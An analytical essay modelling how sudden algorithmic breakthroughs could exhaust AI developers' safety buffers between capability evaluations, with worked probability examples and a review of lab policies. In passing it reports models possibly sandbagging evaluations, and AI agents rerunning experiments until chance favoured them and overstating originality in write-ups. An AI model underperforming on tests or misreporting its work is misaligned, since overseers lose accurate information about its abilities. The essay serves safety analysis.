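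Citations may also depend on a paper's rank in its field rather than the size of its advance. If the best method of the year gets the most citations whether it brings a 1.2x or a 20x gain, every field will have a similar citation curve however lumpy its progress is. Hanson thinks this unlikely and has asked for clear evidence that lumpiness varies greatly between fields. Sherry and Thompson provide something close to it, though only within computer science, where some algorithm families improved by enormous steps and others hardly changed. AI Impacts' trends also vary. The speed of messages across the Atlantic jumped several times, while cable capacity grew smoothly.

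Secrecy is another problem for the citation argument, because an unpublished discovery gets no citations, however large it is.

Steady research can produce sudden results. Many separate advances went into the atomic bomb, and none of them alone produced a nuclear explosion, so a record of research papers could show steady progress up to the first test.

### Small lumps that are large enough

Hanson could still be right about the danger he had in mind, that one project might dominate the world, because that would probably take a lead worth many years of everyone else's progress. But a buffer can fail after a much smaller jump. A 6x jump equals ten months of progress at Anthropic's illustrative growth rate of 9x a year, and only about 20 months at the 3x a year that comes from algorithmic progress alone.

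Such a jump can occur even when most progress comes from small improvements. In a decade of 3x annual gains, a single 6x discovery would account for only 16% of the total on a log scale, and hundreds of small refinements could account for the rest. Hanson could correctly call that record mostly incremental even if the discovery had breached a safety buffer.

Competition doesn't solve this problem either. If a discovery spreads quickly, every company that adopts it takes the same step towards its own capability threshold, so several companies could breach their thresholds instead of one. Rapid spread does keep any single company from getting far ahead, which is reassuring on Hanson's question.

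Hanson's third step is more useful to a developer. If a new idea needs many smaller improvements to reach its full effect, its gain may be spread over several models, with time to test each one. Relying on this is risky, though, because the developers of CPLEX combined decades of separate ideas into a single 10x gain in their 1998 release.

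## The chance that one breakthrough uses up a buffer

The historical record shows that jumps above 6x happen, but it doesn't show how likely one is between two particular tests. A simple model can calculate the chance of breaching the buffer from guesses about how often large discoveries come and how big they are. The rates and probabilities in the worked examples are illustrative, because nobody has measured how often AI research produces large jumps.

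### Steady growth with occasional jumps

The model splits the growth of effective compute into two parts. Steady growth covers larger training runs and the many small improvements in algorithms. Large discoveries arrive on top of it at random, r times a year on average, and each one multiplies effective compute by some factor M. This is a compound Poisson process, the standard model for random events of random size, such as insurance claims. After T years,

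ln E(T) = ln E(0) + sT + ln M₁ + ln M₂ + … + ln M_N

E is effective compute, s is the rate of steady growth on a log scale, and N is the number of large discoveries, which averages rT but is often zero. This fits the history Gundlach and colleagues describe, in which rare architecture changes interrupt long periods of small refinements.

Average growth on a log scale is s plus r times the average of ln M. A trend fitted to a long record measures only this sum, not the size of each term.

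The chance of a breach follows in five steps:

1. At the last test the model was just below the alarm level, so the whole buffer B is still unused.
2. Over a window of T years, steady growth multiplies effective compute by e^(sT). That leaves slack of K = B/e^(sT) for a jump.
3. A discovery causes a breach if its multiplier exceeds K. Call the chance of this S. The timing within the window doesn't matter, because the steady growth before and after the discovery multiplies to the same total.
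4. Discoveries of this size arrive rS times a year, so a window contains rTS of them on average.
5. To find the chance of none, cut the window into k short slices, each with a chance of rTS/k. The chance that all of them stay empty is (1 − rTS/k)^k, which approaches e^(−rTS) as the slices get shorter.

The chance of a breach in one window is therefore

P = 1 − e^(−rTS)

Earthquake engineers use the same formula. They multiply each possible earthquake's yearly rate by the chance that it shakes a site harder than some limit, add up the results, and convert the total into a probability. The US Geological Survey's guide *What is earthquake hazard?* gives the example of a house on a 100-year floodplain. The average number of floods over 50 years is 0.5, but the chance of at least one is 39%, because some 50-year periods have two or more.

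The formula leaves out breaches that take two discoveries, neither of them large enough alone. This approximation works only because large discoveries rarely coincide. At one discovery every five years, about 0.5% of six-month windows contain two or more. *The principle of a single big jump* describes how a random walk with heavy-tailed steps reaches a very high value essentially through one very large step, which would make the omission harmless. That result doesn't apply here because buffers work on a log scale, and the logarithms of Pareto multipliers are not heavy-tailed.

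### A 10x discovery every five years

Suppose effective compute grows 9x a year on average, and a developer with a 6x buffer completes a round of testing every six months. If growth is smooth, effective compute grows 3x between rounds, which leaves 2x of the buffer unused, so the developer never has a breach.

Suppose part of that average comes from a 10x algorithmic discovery that arrives once every five years on average. A 10x gain spread over five years equals 1.58x a year, so other sources of progress have to contribute 9/1.58 = 5.7x a year to keep the average at 9x. Larger training runs contribute 3x, as in Anthropic's illustration, and small algorithmic improvements contribute the remaining factor of 1.9x.

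| Six-month window | Chance | Growth | State of the 6x buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth growth | 100% | 3x | 2x left |
| With jumps, no discovery | 90.5% | 2.4x | 2.5x left |
| With jumps, one discovery or more | 9.5% | 24x or more | Exceeded at least fourfold |

Growth is slower than the smooth trend in a window without a discovery. The developer therefore finishes most windows with more of its buffer left than it planned, and may conclude that the buffer is generous.

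A 10x discovery always exceeds the 2.5x of slack, so S is 1 and the chance of a breach is 1 − e^(−0.2 × 0.5) = 9.5% per window. Over ten windows, or five years, the chance of at least one breach is 63%.

The 63% figure assumes that every window starts with a model just below an alarm level. That may be roughly right for a developer that watches many dangerous abilities, each with its own alarm, or that sets a new alarm whenever an old one goes off. For a single alarm, 63% is much too high, because the model spends most of those years either far below the alarm or already past it. A discovery can carry the model past the threshold only if the model starts the window no more than 4x below the alarm, since 24x growth has to cover both that distance and the 6x buffer. On average, about 1.3 windows start within that range, so the chance of breaching the threshold without an alarm is about one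 in eight.

In this example, doubling the buffer to 12x does not lower the chance of a breach, because the slack is then 5x and one discovery is still worth 10x. At 24x the slack is just over 10x, so a breach takes two discoveries in the same window, and the chance of one falls to 0.5%. A developer could take advantage of this only if it knew in advance how large discoveries would be.

### Discoveries of varying size

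A more realistic version lets the size vary. Suppose the multipliers follow a Pareto distribution that starts at 2x and has an exponent of 1, so the chance that a discovery's multiplier exceeds m is 2/m. Half the discoveries exceed 4x, a fifth exceed 10x, and one in fifty exceeds 100x. This tail is deliberately heavy, close to the most extreme figure for financial returns on innovations.

The average of ln M is now ln 2 + 1, or 1.69. At a rate of 0.27 a year, these discoveries add as much to average growth as one 10x discovery every five years, so steady growth stays at 5.7x a year and the overall average stays at 9x.

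| Buffer | Slack left after steady growth | Chance that a discovery exceeds it | Breach chance per window | Breach chance counting combinations of discoveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6x | 2.5x | 79% | 10.2% | 10.3% |
| 12x | 5.0x | 40% | 5.3% | 5.5% |
| 60x | 25x | 8% | 1.1% | 1.3% |

Enlarging the buffer adds little safety here because doubling it only halves the chance of a breach, and making it ten times as large only cuts the chance to a tenth. When growth is 9x a year, a 6x buffer sets the alarm about 10 months of growth before the threshold, and a 60x buffer sets it 22 months before. With the larger buffer, the developer has to pause or tighten its safeguards a year earlier and still faces a 1% chance of a breach every six months. If growth were smooth, any buffer above 3x would reduce the risk to zero.

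Widening the buffer reduces the breach chance more when the tail is thinner. With an exponent of 2, and 0.39 discoveries a year to keep the same average, the breach chance is 12% with a 6x buffer, 4% with 12x and 0.3% with 60x. The single-jump formula gives 0.1% for the 60x buffer, which is too low because about 70% of the breaches happen in windows with more than one discovery.

With a 6x buffer, the three assumptions about breakthrough size give similar chances, between 9.5% and 12%. Almost any large discovery would use up 2.5x of slack, so the risk depends mainly on how often such discoveries come. With a 60x buffer, the chance ranges from 0.3% to 1.3% and depends much more on the shape of the tail, the part of the distribution that researchers know least about.

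Engineers ordinarily accept much lower risks than these, for example in building codes. According to USGS, the level of shaking with a 10% chance of being exceeded in 50 years was similar to what designers in California were already using in the 1970s. That is about a 0.1% chance every six months. In the Pareto example with an exponent of 1, a developer would need a buffer of about 1,000x to match it, and its alarm would have to go off when the threshold was still three years away at average growth.

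The comparison is loose, since buildings can survive shaking above the design level and a breach doesn't necessarily lead to harm. Barnett and Thiergart point out that when the danger is human misuse, a thorough evaluation after a sudden jump can still catch the new ability before the developer releases the model. They worry more about a model that might act against its developer, because training it and using it internally could already be dangerous.

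### Past innovations beside a 6x buffer

In the examples, a discovery has to exceed 2.5x, not 6x, to cause a breach, because steady growth uses up part of the buffer.

| Innovation | Estimated multiplier | Above 6x? | Above 2.5x? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 9x over the previous year's translation system; 9.6x in a statistical fit; 77x extrapolated to 2017 compute | Yes | Yes |
| Reasoning training | About 10x, with a range of 1x to 100x | Probably | Probably |
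| Mixture-of-experts | 2x, 7x or 20x, depending on the study | Disputed | Disputed |
| Chinchilla scaling | 3.7x at typical 2023 compute; about 7x at 10^23 FLOP | Only in the larger runs | Yes |
| Rescaling signals before each block | 1.87x | No | No |
| Largest NanoGPT speedrun record | 1.47x | No | No |

Every estimate of the transformer's gain exceeds the 6x buffer. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* puts the gain at 10x to 50x at large scale, and contrasts it with multi-query attention, which makes models cheaper to run but gives no gain in training (1x). Most innovations are much closer to multi-query attention than to the transformer, and a 6x buffer would absorb dozens of them.

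Chinchilla scaling is a borderline case. A 3.7x gain on the day after a test would leave 1.6x of a 6x buffer. But steady growth of 2.4x by the end of the window would bring the total to 8.8x, so a developer that kept training as planned would breach its threshold.

The table uses multipliers for general performance, but the ability a buffer guards against may gain much more. In an analysis for Epoch AI, Ho and Berg found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its longest thinking budget gained four times as much on a set of competition mathematics problems as on PhD-level science questions. If the dangerous ability is the one that gains most, S is higher than the general multipliers suggest.

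There is also reason to discount the history, because developers adopted the transformer when training runs were small and far from any dangerous threshold. Its multiplier shows how much of a buffer such a discovery can use up, but it is not evidence that the transformer ever breached one.

### The uncertain rate of discoveries

Three innovations in the table have central estimates above 2.5x: the transformer in 2017, Chinchilla scaling in 2022 and reasoning training in 2024. If they are the only ones between 2012 and 2025, discoveries this large came about once every four years. That is close to the rate in the 10x example, but three events are far too few to estimate a rate precisely.

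McMaster University's *Confidence Intervals for the Mean of a Poisson Distribution* gives the standard calculation. If an observer counts three events, the 95% interval for the true average over the same period runs from 0.62 to 8.77. If the true average were 0.62, there would be a 2.5% chance of three or more events, and if it were 8.77, there would be a 2.5% chance of three or fewer. Dividing these limits by 13 years gives a rate between one discovery every 21 years and one every 18 months.

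If every discovery is large enough to exceed the slack, as in the 10x example, the chance of a breach in a six-month window is about 2% to 29%.

| Discoveries counted in 13 years | Lowest plausible rate | Highest plausible rate | Breach chance per window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | One in 54 years | One in 22 months | 1% to 24% |
| 3 | One in 21 years | One in 18 months | 2% to 29% |
| 4 | One in 12 years | One in 15 months | 4% to 33% |

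An analyst could reasonably count two discoveries, by leaving out Chinchilla scaling as too small, or four, by accepting one of the higher estimates for mixture-of-experts. The choice matters less than the shortage of events, since the range of plausible rates is wide in every row. For three discoveries in 13 years, the highest plausible rate is 14 times the lowest. Earthquake researchers have far more data, yet Zeng and Petersen found in *Uncertainties in Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis for a Poisson Earthquake Occurrence Model* that estimates of how often shaking exceeds a given level are often uncertain by a factor of two or more.

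A different method gives an estimate in the same range. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander applies Lindy's law, a rule of thumb by which something that has lasted nine years has even odds of lasting nine more. The transformer was nine years old, so he puts the chance of an equally important advance within three years at 25%. The same rule gives about 5% for the next six months. These estimates cover only advances on the scale of the transformer, so the chance of any discovery above 2.5x should be higher.

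His list of landmarks also shows how much the count depends on judgement. For the period since 2010, he includes modern deep learning, the transformer, training on human feedback and reasoning. He leaves out Chinchilla scaling, which mattered a good deal for efficiency but was never famous. Four landmarks in sixteen years is again about one every four years, though an advance's fame is not a reliable guide to the size of its multiplier.

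Large discoveries may also come more often in the future than they did in the past. Alexander expects the growing number of researchers to offset the difficulty of finding new ideas, and expects AI systems that do research to speed up progress further. If large discoveries came twice as often as in the 10x example and nothing else changed, the chance of a breach in each window would rise from 9.5% to 18%.

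### Years of passed tests

Years of testing without a breach don't prove that a developer's buffer is adequate. In the 10x example, the chance of going five years without a large discovery is e^(−1), or 37%, so more than a third of developers with this inadequate buffer would have no breaches in ten tests.

Suppose an observer starts out thinking it equally likely that large discoveries never happen and that they happen once every five years on average. After five years without one, the observer should still see a 27% chance that they happen at that rate, down from 50%. That is far too high to justify relying on the buffer.

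The Poisson limits lead to the same conclusion. For zero events, McMaster University gives an upper limit of 3.69, so five years without a breach rule out only rates above 0.74 a year. A breach chance of 31% per window would still be consistent with the record. To show with the same confidence that the chance is below 1%, the developer would need about 184 years of clean tests. Medical researchers have a similar problem when a drug trial turns up no serious side effects. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* recommends exact calculations for such cases, and notes that researchers don't commonly report a confidence interval when they have seen no adverse events.

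Even these calculations favor the developer, because they count every window as a test of the buffer. A breach was very unlikely in any window where the best model was far below the alarm level. A window without a large discovery shows only that the buffer can handle steady growth, which was already clear.

A breach could also go unnoticed, because testers may fail to draw out an ability the model has. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of a model that is partly competent at several component skills and picks up the missing ones from its prompt. Some models might also deliberately do badly on tests. A clean record could therefore mean either that no breach happened or that nobody detected one.

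### Assumptions and their biases

The model overestimates the chance of a breach because it assumes that a discovery comes without warning. A developer usually tries a new method in small experiments before using it in a large training run, and could bring the next evaluation forward if the results looked unusual. The overestimate is smaller for scale-dependent innovations, because small experiments tend to understate their effect.

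It also assumes that a discovery takes full effect at once, which again overstates the risk. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme alternative in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either algorithm quality or training compute, whichever is smaller. Better algorithms then raise capability only until their quality matches the available compute. Suppose compute is three times algorithm quality, in the same units, when a discovery improves algorithm quality 10x. Capability rises only 3x at first, and the rest of the gain requires larger training runs.

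However, the delay may not be enough to prevent a breach. If compute grows 3x a year, capability in this example rises 9x over a six-month window that contains the discovery, which still exceeds a 6x buffer. Post-training discoveries may take effect with almost no delay, because a developer can apply them to models it has already trained. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic expected that the buffer would usually make it unnecessary to withdraw a released model that turned out to be more capable than its tests had shown. A 10x post-training discovery would make that expectation wrong for any released model that had been close to the alarm level.

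Independence is harder to assess. Under the Poisson model, a discovery is equally likely in every window, whatever happened before. Silverberg and Verspagen (2003), in *Breaking the waves*, tested whether major innovations in economic history cluster in time. They found that the number of innovations per period varied more than a Poisson process would produce (overdispersion), but they found no support for stronger claims about regular waves.

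Clustering slightly lowers the average chance of a breach but raises it during active periods. Suppose large discoveries come at 0.4 a year in active periods and never in quiet ones, and each kind of period makes up half of the time. The average rate is still 0.2 a year, and the average breach chance per window falls from 9.5% to 9.1%, but within an active period it is 18%. If AI research behaves this way, the model overstates the risk in quiet periods and understates it just after a breakthrough, when the developer may have little buffer left.

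The model also leaves out the possibility that a discovery speeds up later progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compared progress before and after reasoning models and found an acceleration on three of four measures, all three concentrated in programming and mathematics. If steady growth is faster after a jump, each later window uses up more of the buffer, and the model underestimates the chance of a breach.

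The buffer may be smaller than the developer thinks. If better prompting and tools have already added a factor of 2 since the last test, steady growth leaves 1.3x of a 6x buffer instead of 2.5x. In the Pareto example with an exponent of 1, every discovery would then cause a breach, and the chance per window would rise from 10% to 13%. The increase is modest because most discoveries in that example already exceeded the 2.5x slack. But much smaller gains, such as the 1.47x step in the NanoGPT speedrun, would also exceed a slack of 1.3x, and they are far more common than breakthroughs.

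## How a discovery becomes a more capable model

The breach formula treats a discovery as an instant, unannounced jump in the ability of a developer's best model. In practice, the developer usually spends months on testing and training between a researcher's first good result and a finished model, which gives it several chances to notice the jump coming. The amount of warning depends on the kind of discovery. GPT-3 came three years after the translation paper that introduced the transformer, while a Chinese competitor released a product built with reasoning training four months after OpenAI released its first.

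### From the first experiment to release

A researcher usually begins testing a change to the main training run by training one small model with the new method and another without it, then comparing their losses. If the method helps, the laboratory repeats the comparison at several larger sizes, plots loss against compute for each method, and extends both curves to the size of the next big run. The laboratory then carries out the big run and post-training, has its own staff use the model for a period, and releases it.

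| Stage | Where a jump would show | What could hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Small experiments | Lower loss than the old method at the same compute | The method helps only larger models |
| Scaling tests | A lower or steeper curve | Too few sizes to measure the slope |
| Full training run | Loss below the forecast | A narrow skill improves while average loss barely moves |
| Post-training | Higher scores from the same base model | Test schedules based on loss or compute don't register it |
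| Internal use | Staff hand the model harder work | Impressions are hard to turn into a measurement |
| Release | Outside users find new abilities | Users may keep what they find to themselves |

Anthropic writes in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview that compute is a key ingredient of research because promising ideas "need to be de-risked at scale". This need for testing is the best reason to expect some warning. A gain that appears in the scaling tests also appears in the forecast for the large training run, so the developer can account for it before the more capable model exists.

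In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 innovations that Meta and DeepSeek used to train Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much compute the experiments in each original paper used. Nine used almost none, mostly because they produce the same results more efficiently and don't need a full training run to check. For the rest, experiment compute grew 2.53x a year, much faster than falling chip prices can explain. If that growth continues, the median innovation of 2028 will take about 10^24 FLOP. A project that large needs a budget and approval, so the company's leadership would probably hear about it.

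But about half of the innovations, including the transformer, would have fitted within the compute used to train GPT-2, or on eight H100 chips. All the models trained for the original transformer paper took about 4×10^19 FLOP, which eight H100s running at 40% of their peak speed could do in three and a half hours. Barnett concluded that compute limits alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically. For a safety buffer, his result means that a developer can't rely on large research budgets as a sign of large discoveries, because the first evidence of a 10x gain may come from one small team's overnight run.

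The catalogue leaves out failed experiments and much of the later work that confirmed each method at scale, so laboratories spent more than the figures show. It also omits post-training methods and anything that companies kept secret.

Researchers disagree about how much a laboratory can learn before a large run. In Epoch AI's newsletter, Henry Josephson, one of Sanderson's co-authors, argues that developers needed large amounts of compute to validate the biggest historical gains. Tom Davidson, first author on the post-training survey, objects that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress has not slowed even though few organisations can afford runs at the largest scale. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory now uses dozens or hundreds of H100s. Davidson's view would make a safety buffer easier to plan, because a developer could forecast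 the gain it has to cover. If Josephson is right, the developer confirms the gain late, perhaps during the run that produces the dangerous model.

### Methods that small tests understate

Some methods show little benefit in tests on small models. Multi-query attention saves memory, but in 2019 researchers tried it mainly on small models, when memory was not a serious constraint. According to Epoch AI, its benefits became clear only as models grew.

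A method whose advantage grows steeply with scale is more dangerous because a laboratory may underestimate its gain when adopting it. On Gundlach and colleagues' fitted curves, a hundredfold increase in compute raises the transformer's advantage over an LSTM about sixfold. A developer whose largest test used 1% of the final run's compute would underestimate such a method's gain by a factor of about six if it assumed the gain stayed constant. Estimating how the gain grows with compute would avoid most of this error if the tests covered a wide enough range of sizes.

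The same mistake can cause a laboratory to evaluate a model too late. Suppose the laboratory measures a method's gain once, in small runs, and then estimates effective compute by multiplying raw compute by that fixed number. It plans its next evaluation for when raw compute has grown 4x. If the method's advantage grows with scale as fast as the transformer's, the multiplier grows another 1.7x over the same stretch. Effective compute relative to the old method then rises almost 7x, which exceeds a 6x buffer even without a new discovery.

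Anthropic's 2023 proposal to estimate effective compute from loss avoids this problem. A method with a steeper scaling curve lowers the loss more than expected, which raises the estimate and triggers the test sooner.

### The transformer, 2017 to 2020

Researchers at Google published the transformer in June 2017. OpenAI used the design for GPT-1 in June 2018, GPT-2 in February 2019 and GPT-3 in May 2020. GPT-3 took about 3×10^23 FLOP to train, roughly 14,000 times as much as the larger of the two original transformers.

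The transformer brought an immediate gain of about 9x over the previous year's translation system, and a further gain as training runs grew. On the extrapolated curves, its advantage over an LSTM increased about 40-fold between the original paper and GPT-3. That increase was spread over several models, so a developer with an evaluation programme could have tested GPT and GPT-2 before GPT-3.

A gain that unfolds gradually with scale helps only if training runs also grow gradually. Each new GPT model used roughly 100 times as much compute as the last, so even the delayed part of the gain came in steps of about 6x, on top of the growth in compute. To measure the gain in smaller steps, a developer would have had to stop and test several times within each run. A method of this kind discovered today would start at today's scale, so gains that once took years of scaling to appear would be present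 from the start.

### Reasoning training and the blind spot of loss-based triggers

OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, along with its weights and a paper describing its training. The method behind both models spread much faster than the transformer had, largely because each company could apply it to a big model it had already trained, without a new generation of large training runs.

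This kind of discovery fits the breach formula's assumption of sudden arrival much better than the transformer does. Epoch AI estimates that reasoning training gave o1 a gain of roughly 10x for less than 20% more compute. A trigger based on pretraining loss would have missed this gain, because the base model and its loss were unchanged. A trigger based on total training compute would have recorded an increase of at most 1.2x. Under a rule that requires tests after every 4x increase, the next test would have seemed far off by either measure.

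Measuring the loss again after the reasoning stage wouldn't solve the problem, because that stage isn't meant to lower the loss on web text.

Anthropic's 2023 policy covered this gap with quarterly retests. These would have detected a gain like o1's, but up to three months late, when staff, and perhaps customers, would already have been using the improved model.

It can also be hard to tell which models have had such training. Epoch AI notes that DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary model that R1 was built on, was trained partly on the output of an earlier version of R1. A model that wasn't labelled as a reasoning model therefore already had some of the gain from reasoning training.

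Anthropic now also tracks an index of general ability, the Anthropic ECI (AECI), which it adapted from Epoch AI's capability index. The index combines hundreds of benchmarks and uses each model's best result at any level of thinking effort, so post-training gains count in full. The company can calculate a score only for a model that already exists. Most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, which made that model's score unusually uncertain.

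### When another laboratory makes the discovery

A developer knows about its own experiments, but most of the important methods come from elsewhere. DeepSeek developed five of the 17 innovations that Barnett catalogued for DeepSeek-V3, and he thinks even that share is inflated because companies tend to cite their own work. The rough rate of one large discovery every four years is based on three discoveries, which came from Google, DeepMind and OpenAI. A company that counted only its own breakthroughs would have found one at most, and several leading developers would have found none.

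A laboratory that borrows a method can also skip the slow work of testing whether the idea is sound and finding the settings that make it work, because the discoverer has already done this. The borrower can soon apply the method to its best model. If that model is just below an alarm level, the borrower may have less time to prepare than the discoverer did.

News of a competitor's success is itself a warning. OpenAI published few details about how it trained o1, but from September 2024 every other developer could see that the approach worked and expect something similar in its own models. DeepSeek then published a method they could follow.

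Secrecy slows a discovery's spread but also removes that warning. When METR studied Anthropic's research in 2026, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic evidently thinks a written description could be enough to help a rival. If a secret method leaks or a second laboratory rediscovers it, the next developer to benefit may have had no public sign that it existed.

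### A recent jump at Anthropic

Claude Mythos Preview is the best documented recent case of a sudden gain. Anthropic found that its index rose 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast after a chosen breakpoint as before it, depending on which of three breakpoints it used. The company interviewed the people involved and attributed the gains it could identify to specific advances that human researchers made with little help from the AI models of the time. It said the details were too sensitive to publish.

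Anthropic later placed Mythos Preview 5.8 points above its earlier trend, which had been rising by 13.6 points a year. The difference is about five months of extra progress. At the illustrative growth rate of 9x a year, five months amounts to about 2.5x, almost exactly the slack left at the end of a six-month window in the earlier worked example. A jump of this size could have used up a 6x buffer for a developer whose model was just below the alarm level, even though nobody has described it as a breakthrough comparable to the transformer.

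The researchers who made these advances knew about them before the model was finished. It is much less clear that anyone could have predicted how the advances would affect a particular ability, such as breaking into computer systems.

### Research done with AI

AI systems now do part of the work of improving AI, which could change how often models improve. METR spent eleven weeks examining this at Anthropic, with access to internal benchmark scores, compute data and staff. It estimated that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

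The figure is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4x when the data include other companies' models. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the speed-up. It tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, while other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

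A doubling of this kind could mean steadily faster growth or a single jump at Mythos. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that the public models alone could support a single jump with otherwise unchanged progress. He argues that the unreleased models in METR's data rule this out, because they continue along the steeper line. LessWrong user dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, finds that a combination also fits well, with a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. There are too few models to determine how much of the speed-up was a jump, and a buffer has to cope with both the jump and the faster growth.

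Researchers must have become much more productive for overall progress to double. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that AI assistance speeds up progress in methods but not the growth of training compute. In Anthropic's illustration, methods and training compute each grow 3x a year, so doubling the overall pace on a log scale means going from 9x to 81x a year. If training compute still grows 3x, methods have to improve 27x a year, three times their old pace on that scale. Cotra puts the figure at 2x to 3x to allow for uncertainty in METR's results.

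Research also needs compute for experiments. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, so a speed-up of 2x to 3x takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Cotra raises the labour needed to around 10x because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12x from the company's internal models.

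In April, when staff reported being about four times as productive, Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large, or about 40x. If METR's estimate and the staff reports are both about right, a gain of about 12x was enough. In that case, scarce compute for experiments limited the pace of discovery less than Anthropic had assumed.

The company may also have been slow to recognise the change. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for this kind of acceleration.

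### Can AI systems find large improvements?

Faster research doesn't necessarily mean more frequent breakthroughs. Epoch AI tested this more directly in October 2026 (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to each invent a post-training method that beat a strong baseline, with 3,000 GPU-hours per model and no internet access. Epoch AI compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human-designed method in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither model had seen this method.

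GPT-5.6 Sol recovered 15% of the human method's gain, while Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Sol's score would have been 35% without an adjustment for how much its method slowed training. That method seems to be a copy of earlier work. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups made the results look more original than they were.

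The human paper was probably in the training data of two newer models, but they still didn't match its results. GPT-6 Astra came closest by partly rebuilding the method from memory. Claude Fable 5.1 tried the method and abandoned it after several poor results. So it was hard to carry out a known idea, not only to come up with one.

One task is a narrow basis for a conclusion, and Owen and Bye stress that recent models do far better than those of a year earlier. Anthropic reports another test that suggests the opposite. Mythos Preview rediscovered four of the five key insights in an unpublished machine learning project, while Claude Opus 4.6 found two. But that project had quick and clear feedback, which suits AI agents.

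In late 2026, the evidence for AI speeding up research is much stronger than the evidence for AI making large discoveries by itself. But people can also make large discoveries more often when agents run their experiments. About half of the innovations Barnett studied would have fitted on eight H100s, so a company with 10,000 such chips free for research could run more than a thousand projects of that size at once. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI's research organisation logs 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labour. Large gains should become more frequent if they come from trying many ideas, but if they depend on large, expensive scaling tests, cheap labour will mostly add small gains.

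### More small gains or more large ones

A developer needs to know which of these is happening, because they affect a buffer differently. The earlier example assumed a 6x buffer and 9x growth a year, with a 10x discovery every five years on average and a model just below an alarm level at the start of every window. Now suppose AI assistance doubles the overall pace, to 81x a year.

| What speeds up | Growth in six months without a large discovery | Chance of a breach in a year, tests every six months | Chance of a breach in a year, tests every three months |
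|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (9x a year) | 2.4x | 18% | 18% |
| Only small, steady gains | 7.1x | 100% | 18% |
| Steady gains and large discoveries equally | 5.7x | 33% | 33% |
| Only large discoveries | 2.4x | 68% | 68% |

If only the small gains speed up, a six-month testing schedule always fails because ordinary growth exceeds the buffer in every window. The developer can bring the risk back to its earlier level by testing twice as often. A rule that measures the interval between tests in effective compute makes this adjustment automatically, although the worst-case slack of 1.5x then lasts about one month instead of two.

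Testing more often does not reduce the risk from large discoveries. A 10x step is bigger than the whole buffer, so it causes a breach however recent the last test was. In the last row, large discoveries arrive a little more than once a year, and the chance of a breach is the same on either testing schedule. In years without one, this developer's record looks identical to that of a developer whose research has not sped up.

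These figures are still based on the assumption that discoveries come without warning. Faster research makes that assumption more accurate, even if AI systems never find a large improvement themselves. If agents cut the time for scaling tests from three months to three weeks, a developer would have only three weeks between a surprising result and the big training run to prepare its safeguards.

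## Evaluation rules and buffers that allow for jumps

Anthropic has dropped its 6x buffer without replacing it with another number. Like OpenAI, it now relies largely on reviewing models as they move into use. These reviews can catch a sudden gain whatever its cause, but only after the more capable model exists. A developer could deal with a jump earlier by widening its buffer to cover rare large discoveries, or by testing whenever its researchers find an unusually effective method.

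### Company rules in late 2026

Anthropic began loosening its 2023 rule in October 2024. It kept the 4x trigger but replaced the quarterly tests with tests after six months of accumulated post-training improvements, because it had found that the three-month schedule led its teams to test often rather than thoroughly. Anthropic also admitted, in a review of its first year under the policy, that it had not designed the tests in one domain to establish the 6x buffer. It considered the risk minimal at the current stage, "where capability improvements happen more smoothly with scale", but expected that it might need numerical predictions later.

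Under the version in force since July 2026, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. It also publishes an extra analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any it has analysed. For a model used only inside the company, it has 30 days to publish the analysis after concluding that the model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

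A jump from post-training, which the old compute trigger could miss, would also set off the extra analysis. But staff may already be using the model when the 30 days begin, and Anthropic gives no number for "significantly". Outside a few special cases, the company does not promise to stop training in the meantime. Its August 2026 *Risk Report* lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale".

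One of Anthropic's triggers does take expected progress into account. The company's threshold for automated AI research is met if it observes or expects AI progress at twice the earlier pace and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic declared the threshold met in November based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, the company had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. A trigger based on expectations can go off before a dangerous model exists, which is what a developer facing a jump needs. However, a 10x discovery by human researchers would not set this one off, because automation would not be the cause.

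Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses early-warning tests with alert thresholds, set to go off if a model might reach a dangerous level of ability before the next round of testing. In the first version, from May 2024, the company aimed to test after every 6x increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. It may test more often or move the alert threshold if the rate of progress suggests that its safety buffer is too small. These adjustments are sensible for a lasting acceleration, but they come too late for a single jump, because the measured rate changes only after a model has made the jump.

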